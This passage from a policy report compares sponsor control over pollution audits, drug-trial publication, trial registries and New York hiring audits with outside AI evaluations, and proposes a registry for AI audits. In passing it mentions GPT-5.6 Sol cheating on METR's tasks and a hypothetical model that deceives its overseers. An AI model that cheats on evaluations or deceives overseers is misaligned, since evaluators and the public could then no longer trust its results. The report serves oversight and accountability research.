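An auditor who depends on the audited company for work can also give it a favourable report, even if the company has no right to block or edit the report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat requires many highly polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and submits a report to both the plant and the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, so even without a veto over the report, it can hire a more lenient auditor the next year. In a study of these audits, control plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000,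 so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. To find out how much the plants polluted, independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to a sample of them and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in the air), but the colleges found that 59% did. Readers saw the lower rate even though no one had vetoed or cut a report.

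The auditors' particulate readings were also suspiciously clustered just under the limit. In 73% of the audits, the reading was between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number slightly below the limit than to measure a very low one. The false reports therefore hid some of the cleanest plants as well as the dirty ones.

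Plants running more cleanly on audit days wouldn't easily explain why so many readings landed just under the limit. The plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters or turned down their boilers, but the plants in the reformed system also knew the dates in advance.

About half of the plants were in the reformed system, where Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The colleges rechecked 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

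Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come only from using more honest auditors. The plants, especially the dirtiest ones, responded by polluting less. But some bias remained under the reform. Auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants.

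In Gujarat too, roughly 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, even though the regulator could close them for not filing. These missing reports can't explain the false readings, because the team compared the auditors' and colleges' measurements of the same pollutants at the same plants.

The reform combined several changes, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. They also argued that the changes depended on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep getting work even if someone rechecked the readings.

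AI evaluators differ from the Gujarat auditors in important ways. The auditors made up numbers, which is much worse than leaving out a claim that might annoy a company, and METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. But AI companies decide which evaluators to invite back, a power the reform took away from the plants.

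## Did journal rules and university policies protect the right to publish?

Journal rules and university policies helped most against the crudest restriction, a contract that let a drug company decide whether to publish a trial's results. By 2005, most American medical schools would refuse to sign one. The schools disagreed about subtler kinds of control, such as letting the company write the article. The journals that had pressed for higher standards largely relied on authors' own assurances that they had met those standards.

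### The editors' threat to refuse papers

In September 2001, the editors of 11 medical journals, including JAMA, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that they would not review or publish a study if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. The announcement appeared in a joint editorial, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*. The editors belonged to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group that writes common rules for medical papers.

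The editors thought competition had weakened academic researchers. In 2000, commercial research firms received 60% of drug companies' research grants in the United States, and academic researchers 40%. Sponsors could therefore dictate terms. Many investigators accepted contracts that gave them no access to the raw data and little part in interpreting it, because they knew the sponsor would otherwise find someone else.

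The journals' threat also gave the sponsor something to lose, because companies use articles in respected journals to market their products. An investigator could now tell a company that a veto would keep the trial out of the journals the company most wanted. Because the editors acted together, the company couldn't take the paper from JAMA to The Lancet.

The editors required authors to disclose their own role and the sponsor's. Many of the editors also planned to ask the responsible author to sign a statement that he or she accepted full responsibility for the trial, had access to the data, and controlled the decision to publish. A sponsor could still review the manuscript for a fixed period, for example 30 to 60 days, to file for patents, but it could not obstruct publication of the full results, including data that made its product look bad.

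The rules printed below the editorial were less strict, stating that editors "may choose not to consider" an article if the sponsor had asserted control over publication. The sample statement for authors covered access to the data and the accuracy of the analysis, but not the decision to publish. An author could therefore have signed it honestly even if the sponsor had held a veto over publication and decided not to use it.

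That sample statement was still in ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), although authors must now also declare any restrictions on submitting the report. ICMJE also tells authors to avoid agreements with for-profit or non-profit sponsors that interfere with their access to all the study's data or their ability to analyse it and "to prepare and publish manuscripts independently when and where they choose". Journals may ask to see the agreement in confidence.

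ICMJE (2026) revised its guidance on sponsor agreements in January and added a section on access to data. When academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have "accessed the primary data and be able to participate in the analysis". ICMJE also says research agreements should explicitly guarantee authors' access. The addition is useful because academic authors often play no part in analysing industry-funded trials.

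Many other journals use the ICMJE rules, but the committee says it has no authority to monitor or enforce them outside its own members. In May 2025, it stopped listing journals that claimed to follow the rules.

### What medical schools' contracts contained

Kevin Schulman and colleagues at Duke University soon checked whether universities' contracts met the new standard. They approached all 122 American medical schools in the main national association and interviewed officials at 108 of them (89%) between November 2001 and January 2002. The median school had signed 103 contracts in the previous year, each to act as one site in a larger trial.

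Very few of those contracts met the standard. Duke Health's *Agreements for Industry-Sponsored Clinical Trials Often Fail to Protect Researchers’ Independence* (2002) reports that, at the median school, only 1% of site contracts guaranteed the final article's authors access to all the trial's data. Fewer than 1% guaranteed publication, and fewer than 1% required an independent publications committee. About 40% addressed editorial control of the article in some way. Among schools that coordinated a whole trial, the median share of contracts with full data access was 50%.

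Most contracts gave investigators the data from their own site, but one site's data are not much use in a large trial. Schulman gave the example of 50 patients at Duke in a trial of 10,000. An analysis of those 50 would almost never show whether the drug worked, so a hospital with full rights to its own data might still be unable to contradict the sponsor.

According to KFF Health News, the Wall Street Journal reported that the editors' recommendations had "largely been ignored". That conclusion was premature, because Schulman's team began its interviews about two months after the editorial and most of the contracts predated it. The survey is better evidence of how weak the contracts were at the start than of how universities responded. It also counted missing guarantees, and a contract that doesn't guarantee publication can still allow it. The team documented no cases of suppression.

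Universities' procedures also left gaps, because ethics committees usually saw a trial's protocol but not its contract with the sponsor. Schulman said in Relias Media's *Industry-sponsored studies may need more protections* that the contract binds the sponsor legally and the protocol does not. Only 17 of the schools said their committee routinely reviewed the contracts, which university lawyers and the sponsor often negotiated without the investigator. A committee could approve a protocol that promised publication without knowing that the contract allowed the sponsor to prevent it.

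OpenAI's informal understanding with METR about the GPT-5.6 Sol review had a similar weakness, because it did not limit OpenAI's legal rights.

### What administrators said they would refuse

Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005), in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, asked research administrators which clauses their offices would accept, and received answers from 107 of 122 medical schools. Health Care Renewal's *A Troubling Study of the Contracts Between Medical Schools and Corporate Research* (2005) gives a response rate of 91% because it excludes four schools that did no clinical research.

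More than 85% of the administrators would reject a clause that let the sponsor revise the manuscript or decide whether to publish the results. They agreed much less about clauses that gave the sponsor other ways to influence an article.

| Clause | Would allow | Would refuse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor may insert its own statistical analyses in the article | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| The sponsor may draft the article | 50% | 40% | 11% |
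| Investigators may not share data with third parties after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

A company can change an article's message by inserting an analysis, even if it can't veto publication. By these figures, about a quarter of medical schools would have agreed in advance to the kind of addition that Immune Response demanded in the Remune trial.

Even a small minority of lenient schools helps a company that is willing to look around. If a sponsor approached five schools at random, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would let it insert analyses was about 75%. If 15% of schools would not rule out a veto, which is about the highest share consistent with the survey, the chance of finding at least one among five is 56%. A large trial needs many sites, so one lenient school isn't enough to run it, but one may be enough if the sponsor mainly wants a well-known academic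 to lead the trial and sign the article.

The survey recorded what administrators said they would do, and they had an obvious reason to describe their offices as strict. Its figures on disputes that arose after a contract was signed may be more reliable, because they concern actual events. In the previous year, 75% of the schools had at least one such dispute with a sponsor over payment, 30% had one over intellectual property, and 17% had one over control of the data or access to it.

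When researchers later asked investigators themselves about similar clauses, a relatively large proportion would accept provisions that gave the sponsor considerable control over the release of results. Investigators may therefore need protection from their own willingness to sign, which is a good argument for having a university office negotiate contracts. The head of the office that does this at Massachusetts General Hospital estimated that 30% to 50% of the contracts companies sent had unacceptable publication clauses, which the hospital had to renegotiate.

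However, a university office protects researchers only if it asks for good terms. The University of Nevada, Reno's *IRB Assessment of Clinical Trial Agreement for Sponsored Research* offers sample wording under which researchers send the sponsor a draft two months before submitting it, and the sponsor may not withhold approval "unreasonably". If the sponsor doesn't respond within 30 days, the researchers may publish. This is better than OpenAI's published clause, but the sponsor can still refuse approval, and a researcher who thinks the refusal is unreasonable may have to prove it in court.

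### The model agreements

Schulman wanted universities to use one standard contract. About 25 American research institutions later worked with companies to write one, the *Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement* (ACTA, 2014). Its main purpose was to save time. UIDP, a partnership of universities and companies that helped develop it, cites a 2010 study in which negotiations took 103 days on average, or 73 days if the parties already had a master agreement. Companies therefore had their own reason to accept the standard terms, including those on publication. Using the agreement is voluntary.

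The ACTA lets the hospital or university publish its data and results. The institution must send the sponsor a draft at least 30 days before submission and consider any comments in good faith, but it is "under no obligation to incorporate Sponsor's suggestions". The sponsor can delay publication by up to 60 more days to file a patent. In this report's terms, the sponsor has rights to factual comment, a short delay and limited redaction.

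The limit on redaction is the most useful part for AI audits. The sponsor may ask the institution to remove the sponsor's confidential information, but the institution has to do so only if the article can still give a "complete and accurate presentation and interpretation of the Study results". For publication purposes, the trial's data and results don't count as confidential. In an AI audit, the same terms would protect more than SecureBio's rule on unfavourable results does, because they would also cover any detail that readers needed to interpret a finding.

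Under the ACTA, the sponsor owns the data, but the institution keeps the right to use them in publications. An AI evaluator could ask for the same arrangement if a company insisted on owning the test records, although OpenAI's published terms are much more restrictive.

The ACTA gives weaker protection in trials with many sites, which are the trials it was written for. The first article must normally combine the results from every site. If none is submitted, a hospital can publish its own results 18 months after the trial ends, or sooner if the sponsor confirms that there will be no joint article. A hospital not taking part in the joint article must also wait 18 months to request the combined data. Publishing the full results first is reasonable, but 18 months would be far too long for an AI audit, since METR's reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were only about ten months apart.

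A revision of November 17, 2025 changed about 20 clauses. *ACTA Template Updates* (2026), a summary by the clinical trial services company WCG, lists only one change to the publication terms, which affects the 18-month wait for the combined data. The study now counts as complete only after the "final database lock", when the sponsor closes the data to further changes. This makes the starting date clearer but also gives a slow sponsor more time. Long checks like those in the ENHANCE trial could now postpone the start of the 18 months.

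Britain's health department and its drug industry association published their first model agreement in 2003, according to the guidance to the current *Model Clinical Trial Agreement (mCTA)* (2026). Earlier versions gave the sponsor more time than the ACTA does. The sponsor had at least 60 days to review a draft and could ask for a delay of up to six months to protect its intellectual property. HRA's *Clinical trials regulations updated suite of UK model agreements now in use* (2026) announced versions updated to reflect new rules on drug trials, for use from April 28, 2026.

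### How much the rules achieved

The best argument for a shared minimum standard is that it makes a veto easier for universities to refuse. A university that refuses on its own may lose the trial to a competitor. If every university refuses, the sponsor has to drop the clause or use commercial sites, and commercial sites don't solve the sponsor's problem if the main journals also reject trials run under a veto. The broad agreement among administrators in 2005 suggests that a standard against outright vetoes had taken hold. It's harder to say how much of this was due to the journal editors, because the University of California had banned such clauses before Dong signed hers in 1988, and there was no earlier survey with the same questions.

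Evidence from the contracts is less encouraging than the administrators' answers. Sponsor ownership or approval was at least as common in the Danish protocols of 2004 as it had been a decade earlier, although Denmark's medical journal was one of the 11 whose editors had signed the editorial.

The journals' disclosure rule was weak because the person signing the statement might have something to hide. Editors could ask for the contract but didn't have to, and they couldn't tell from the statement alone whether it was true. Kasenda and colleagues found restrictions in trial protocols that most of the articles never mentioned and some contradicted. The trials they studied began around the time of the editorial, so many of the articles probably came out after the rule took effect.

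Asking about the sponsor sometimes revealed a problem. *Conflicts of Interest*, an article published by the fitness company CrossFit, describes how Frank Davidoff, then editor of the Annals of Internal Medicine, phoned authors who had repeatedly failed to tone down their conclusions. They told him that their sponsors, whom the paper had not identified, didn't want them to. Davidoff learned this because he followed up on something odd, and a signed form might not have revealed it.

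Editors also couldn't help if a sponsor used its veto before submission, because there was then no statement to sign and no paper to refuse. The threat of refusal could still deter a company from asking for a veto at the start, but only if the company wanted to publish. A company that expected bad results had little reason to worry about it. ICMJE later tried to close this gap by making public trial registration a condition of publication.

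### Who could refuse a compromised AI audit?

AI evaluators usually publish their own reports, so an evaluator who objects to an approval clause can't argue that it would make the work unpublishable. The evaluator's bargaining power has to come from whatever else the company wants from the evaluation, which is mainly credibility. A company can cite an outside evaluation to customers, investors and governments as evidence that somebody independent has examined its model, but anyone whose trust the company needs could disregard a report that it had the power to block.

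Evaluators could do some of this themselves by agreeing not to let a company cite their work in a system card unless they controlled the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum has already written a common standard, and a few evaluators can agree more easily than 122 medical schools. But evaluators are in much the same position as the universities were, because they need the company's cooperation to do their work. One reputable evaluator with looser terms could give a company the outside endorsement it wants, or the company could publish only its own tests.

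Large customers and insurers don't need access to unreleased models, so they can more easily insist that auditors be free to publish. A bank that plans to use an AI agent could ask to see the publication clause along with the audit report, and give the report little weight if the AI company had a veto. However, a bank is likely to care more about leaks of its customers' data than about whether a model deceives its developer, and might accept a report that left out deception.

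Unlike journal editors, a regulator that required audits would know which reports to expect and could ask about a missing one. It could also require the company to hand over the full contract, so it wouldn't have to trust a signed statement. Such authority looks like the closest substitute for the journals' power. The regulator would need some independence from the rest of the government, because public agencies have also pressed researchers to change or delay unwelcome findings.

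## Did trial registries and reporting laws stop results from disappearing?

Trial registries have made missing results much easier to find, but many results are still missing. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no posted results for 29.6% of the studies highly likely to be legally required to report them. Registries also show when authors have changed what a trial was meant to measure, though leading journals have often published papers with such changes.

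### What a registry records

A trial registry is a public database in which a sponsor describes a trial before anyone knows the results. An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, lists the trial's purpose, design, locations, recruitment status, eligibility criteria and the outcomes the team will measure. The primary outcome is the main test of whether the treatment works, and the others are secondary.

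Suppose a company registers a trial of a painkiller, with pain after 12 weeks as the primary outcome, and the trial ends in June 2025. If no results have appeared by the end of 2026, anyone can see that they are missing and ask the company why. If an article reports that the drug reduced pain after four weeks, a reader can see from the registry entry that the authors switched outcomes.

Switching outcomes matters because a team that measures enough of them will probably find one that looks good. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of seeming to help on any one outcome, a team that measures 20 unrelated outcomes has about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent benefit.

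Readers can't learn from registration alone what a missing report would have contained. Reporting laws require the sponsor to post a summary of the results in the registry, even if no journal publishes an article. An approval clause is therefore less useful to a drug company, which can block the investigator's article but must still post the results itself.

### How registration became compulsory

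Congress provided for the American trial registry in a 1997 law, and it opened in 2000. In September 2004, ICMJE, the group of journal editors behind the 2001 rules on sponsors, announced that its members would publish only registered trials. Trials that began enrolling in July 2005 or later had to be registered before the first patient enrolled. Because a company had to decide whether to register a trial before it knew the results, it couldn't register only its successes.

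The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) added a requirement to post results. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) explains that results are generally due within a year of the trial's primary completion date, which is roughly when the team collects the last data on the primary outcome. A company seeking approval for a new product or a new use can delay posting for up to two years after that date, and any sponsor can ask for an extension for good cause.

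The rule implementing the law took effect only in January 2017, almost a decade after the law passed. The law also leaves out most research, including early-stage drug trials and studies that only observe patients. Califf and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, cite a preliminary analysis in which fewer than 15% of the registered studies started between January 2017 and January 2023 appeared to be covered.

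A 2014 European Union regulation also requires sponsors to post the main results within a year and allows fines, but it did not apply until January 2022. Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026) reports that fines are rare. Of the trials that finished in France in 2021, registries had results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials and 21% of public-sector ones. Those trials ended before the regulation applied, so the figures are a better guide to sponsors' earlier reporting habits than to the regulation's effect.

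### Did registration change what trials reported?

Large heart trials reported far fewer successes after registration became standard. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 drug and dietary supplement trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials but none of the earlier ones had been registered before publication.

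Registration is a plausible explanation, because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to present that outcome as the main one, about half of them could have reported a success, which is close to the earlier rate. This explanation would also mean that publicly funded researchers had been picking their best results without a company telling them to.

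But a before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed at about the same time. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative explanation, that later trials more often compared the treatment with a strong existing drug, because the share using a placebo was similar before 2000 (60%) and afterwards (64%). They couldn't rule out that general care for heart patients had improved, which would leave a new treatment less room to help. NHLBI had also become directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had led most of the earlier ones. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, no statistical analysis can separate the effect of registration from the effect of the date.

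The trials' start dates weaken the case further. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then. Two of them appeared in print in 2000, so they had been registered for a few months at most. Registering late could still have stopped authors from switching outcomes after seeing the results. But many of these teams had probably chosen their primary outcome years before registering it, which suggests they would have reported it anyway.

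The 2022 update of *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* also found more accurate reporting for newer drugs than for older ones, but that comparison has the same weakness as the heart study. The FDA approved the first of the newer drugs in 2008, so that drug's main trials must have been mostly finished before the 2007 law could affect them. The journals' 2004 announcement or the bad publicity drug companies were getting at the time may have had more influence.

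A more convincing test would compare trials that had to register with similar trials from the same years that did not. A government could make this comparison possible by introducing the requirement at different times for different kinds of trials. Without such a test, it is reasonable to think that registration helped, but not to treat the fall from 57% to 8% as the size of its effect.

### Switched outcomes in five leading journals

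A registry entry can expose a switched outcome only if someone compares it with the article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over several weeks from October 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to report the outcomes they specified in advance and explain any changes.

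*Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes a check of 67 trials, in which the articles left out 354 outcomes that the researchers had specified in advance and added 357 new ones without saying so, an average of more than five of each per trial. The count treats primary and secondary outcomes alike, so many of the changes may have been minor, and some of the missing outcomes may have been meant for a later article. But readers couldn't tell which changes were important, because the articles didn't mention them.

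The team then wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters (40%). Some journals published all the letters they received and others published none. Half of the published letters took more than three months to appear, by which time many doctors would have read the original article and stopped thinking about it.

The authors' replies suggest that some of the switching came from confusion. In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues describe researchers who thought they could still "pre-specify" an outcome after the trial had begun, or who dismissed their own registry entries as unreliable. Researchers with these beliefs can switch outcomes without meaning to deceive. The editors had less excuse, because they had promised to enforce the standard and had just received a letter explaining the problem.

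These were some of the world's best-resourced journals, and the evidence they needed was public. A pre-registered plan for an AI evaluation would likewise be of little use unless an outside reader was willing to check the report against it and had somewhere to publish any discrepancies.

### Missing results and missing fines

Compliance with the American reporting law was poor in its first years. DeVito and colleagues (2020) used ClinicalTrials.gov data from September 2019 to find every trial that was due to report under the law. They found that only 1,722 of 4,209 trials (41%) had reported by the one-year deadline (cited in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*). They also found that 64% had reported at some point, so about 36% had posted nothing.

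The FDA's finding that 29.6% of covered trials had no reported results suggests some improvement since then, but the two analyses may have identified covered trials differently. Reporting is still slow. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to public posting was longer than the one-year limit.

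The FDA can't tell from an empty entry whether a trial's results were bad. The 29.6% therefore doesn't support the claim by the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, that companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results" far too often. Companies also report better than publicly funded researchers do in both the American and French data. Califf and colleagues point to confusion about what the law covers and how to submit results, and say that a central office with experience of the system helps. Large drug companies can afford such an office, whereas a hospital doctor who ran one trial and then changed jobs may never submit the results.

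Results missing from a registry may still have been published elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had summary results in the registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years, usually in a journal article. Still, only 64% of these trials had been registered in advance, so readers had no reliable record of the original plan for more than a third of them.

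Under the law, the FDA can fine an offender up to $10,000 a day, starting 30 days after a formal notice, so a company that ignored a notice for a year could owe more than $3 million. But the agency rarely issues formal notices. It first sends a preliminary notice, and FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 of these since 2013 but only 8 formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page lists the eight recipients and shows no fine against any of them.

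In March 2026, the FDA tried a milder approach on a larger scale, messaging more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials that seemed to lack required results. Formal enforcement has continued slowly. The agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex Pharma, in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

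Califf and colleagues defend the gradual approach and say it has been very effective for the trials that received notices. That may well be true, since most sponsors would rather post results than argue with their regulator. But if notices nearly always work, that is a good reason to send more of them, because a sponsor that knows how few the FDA sends has little reason to hurry.

Sponsors seem more likely to complete a study and publish its results when the FDA has asked for that particular study. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research on drugs for which the FDA had required or agreed on further studies at the time of approval. Sponsors completed these studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. It probably helped that the FDA was waiting for the studies and had power over a product already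 on sale.

Outsiders can do some of the checking because the registry is public. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford, lists overdue trials by sponsor and estimates the fines the US government could have imposed. The institute built it because the FDA wasn't publicly tracking compliance.

### Pre-registering AI evaluations

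AI evaluators have no equivalent registry, but *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol in which they write down their plans in advance. In the first three phases, the evaluators decide what they want to find out, choose their tests, specify how they will analyse the results and draw up a project plan. They submit all of this to a repository that records the date, and only then collect the data, analyse them and draw conclusions. Finally, they publish a report that explains every departure from the plan.

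The protocol lets evaluators change their plans if they document the changes, for example when a pilot test shows that a question is badly worded. This flexibility is important in AI because a model may do something nobody planned for. For example, the time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on which of three rules METR used to count attempts in which the model cheated. If METR had registered a rule for cheating in advance, readers would have known which estimate was the main one. METR instead published the estimates under all three rules. This also protects readers from selective reporting, as long as the evaluator publishes every estimate.

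PREP-Eval is voluntary, and Carro and colleagues consider it particularly valuable for small and medium-sized teams without an established evaluation process. It addresses evaluators who pick their best results or change their aims after seeing the data, but not a company that blocks the final report. A public, dated plan would at least show that somebody had planned one.

In a 2026 survey of 121 experts, a proposal to preregister AI evaluation plans fell short of consensus. Most of the experts may still have supported it, since a proposal can miss a consensus threshold even with majority support. But an evaluator who asks a company to accept registration can't yet call it standard practice.

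Better records of published results would not fill the gap. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models and flags missing details. The system deliberately leaves out commitments made before a test, because these rarely appear in published documents, and the paper refers readers to preregistration systems for them. For 98% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported results. If that organisation leaves out a bad result, readers usually have no second source that would reveal it.

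### What an AI audit registry would have to record

A registry for AI audits would need to record what the company does as well as what the evaluator plans to do. The entries below would let readers detect the main ways a finding can disappear.

| Entry | When the evaluator files it | What readers could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the evaluator and the company, and the start date | Before access begins | An audit that never led to a report |
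| The model or system, including the exact version | Before testing | A company that submits one version for testing and releases another |
| The questions, the planned tests and their number | Before testing | A test missing from the report |
| Rules for counting unclear results, such as cheating | Before testing | A count chosen because it looked better |
| The company's review rights, ownership of the data and any payment | Before access begins | A veto that the report doesn't mention |
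| The expected publication date | Before access begins | A delay |
| Dated changes to the plan, including access that the company refused | During the audit | A test dropped after an early bad result |
| How the audit ended, and who decided to end it | At the end | A silent exit |

The last entry would have shown whether any company dropped out of METR's pilot. The entry for the exact version needs more detail than it would for a drug trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on people who use AI, warns that researchers often under-report the model version, prompts, settings and departures from their original plans. These details also matter when an evaluator tests a model directly.

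Evaluators who work inside a company can't list every test in advance, because they go there partly to find out what to look for. They could register their main questions and mark anything else in the report as exploratory. Suppose a team registers a plan to test whether a model deceives its overseers, then discovers that the company's monitoring tool was switched off for a week. The team should publish the discovery, but tell readers that it wasn't looking for this problem and could have missed a similar one elsewhere in the company.

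The deadline for results would also have to be much shorter than in drug trials. American law allows a year for those, which would give an AI company time to wait until it had released a newer model. A few weeks after testing ends would be more useful for a short evaluation, and an embedded one would need longer.

### What a company might object to

The most serious objection is that a registry entry could reveal an unreleased model. If an evaluator registers a test of a new OpenAI model in June, competitors learn that a launch may be close. An entry for a biological weapons test could suggest that the company expects the model to be dangerous.

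A sealed entry would answer much of this objection. The evaluator would file the full plan with the registry, which would at first publish only the date the audit began. The registry would publish the rest when the company released the model or after a fixed period, perhaps six months, whichever came first. Without the fixed period, the entry for a model the company never released would stay sealed permanently.

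The registry's staff would have to keep the sealed entries secret, and some companies might not trust them to. An evaluator could instead publish a cryptographic hash of its plan, which is a short code computed from the text. Changing even one word of the plan would produce a different code, so once the evaluator released the plan, anyone could check that nobody had rewritten it. But the hash wouldn't force anyone to release the plan, and readers would learn very little from a code that nobody ever explained. A hash therefore works best alongside a registry that records which company it belongs to.

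Under drug law, a company seeking approval can delay posting a trial's results, but the trial itself stays in the registry. AI companies could similarly ask to delay publishing sensitive findings without keeping the whole audit secret. They sometimes announce audits themselves, as OpenAI did with its embedded evaluators in November 2026, so an audit's existence isn't always secret.

Registration wouldn't have to leak test questions, because the registry needs only a description of what they test, and evaluators have their own reasons to keep them private. Companies have more reason to worry that readers would assume the worst about an audit that ended early, since an audit can stop because a key engineer leaves or the company cancels the model for commercial reasons. The company should be able to add its explanation to the entry, and the evaluator should be able to say if it disagrees.

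A company could also respond by refusing audits. A drug company must run trials to sell its product, but many AI companies can still release a model without an outside audit. If a registry led the companies with the most to hide to refuse audits, readers would know less about them than they would from a redacted report of a private audit. This is a reason to begin with evaluations that companies already want, such as those they cite in their system cards.

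Evaluators should probably file the registry entries themselves, unlike in drug trials, where the sponsor is usually responsible. Evaluators have less reason than the companies to hide an audit, and there are few enough of them to agree on a common form. But OpenAI's published terms treat the agreement itself as confidential, so an evaluator bound by them could need OpenAI's permission to register an audit. The evaluator would have to get that permission in the contract, before seeing anything the company might want to hide.

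## What has company control done to AI and algorithm audits so far?

The strongest evidence comes from New York City, where some companies paid for audits of their hiring software and then didn't publish them, although a city law required them to. There is less evidence about advanced AI models. The best-documented case is an outside investigation of a hacking incident at OpenAI. The company limited which questions the investigators could answer and could remove non-public information from their report. No public case shows a company changing an AI evaluator's conclusion.

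### New York's missing hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test those tools every year for racial and sex bias, and must post the results on their own websites. The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women to the next round, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

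In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these audits in late 2023. The students searched as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The team found audits for 18 of 391 employers (5%), including 14 of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist" a decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so of two employers using identical software, only one might need an audit. When the team wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others should have. The same problem arises in Dye's model of disclosure, where a company that keeps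 quiet about bad news can pass for one with no news.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from interviews with 17 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. Wright and colleagues, who drew on those interviews, report that more than one auditing firm had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the finished audit, though the public was supposed to see it. We don't know how many clients did this or what their audits found.

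These companies had a financial reason not to post a report. The law doesn't require an employer to fix or drop a biased tool, but a posted report with a ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue. The fine for not posting is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine.

The published audits look as we would expect if companies were withholding the worst ones. Wright and colleagues found 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, of which only nine (2%) were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in the interviews that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below that threshold. The two findings are hard to compare because one is about ratios and the other is about tools. A single low ratio puts a tool below the threshold, and the nine low ratios could have come from one report or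 several. Employers with fairer tools may also have been more willing to have them audited at all. Wright and colleagues say their data fit publication bias but can't prove it.

They also describe an audit report that an employer posted, then took down before the study began. It showed ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. Readers know about it only because other researchers had archived a copy. The employer didn't answer the team's questions, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

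More audits have appeared since. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 that had become public by early November 2024. That is still few for a city with many thousands of employers, although nobody knows how many of them use a tool the law covers.

Official enforcement has done little to find the missing reports. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published a review of the city department that enforces the law. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) says the department had particular trouble spotting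 violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The department relied on complaints, but applicants who don't know an employer uses a tool have no reason to complain about a missing audit.

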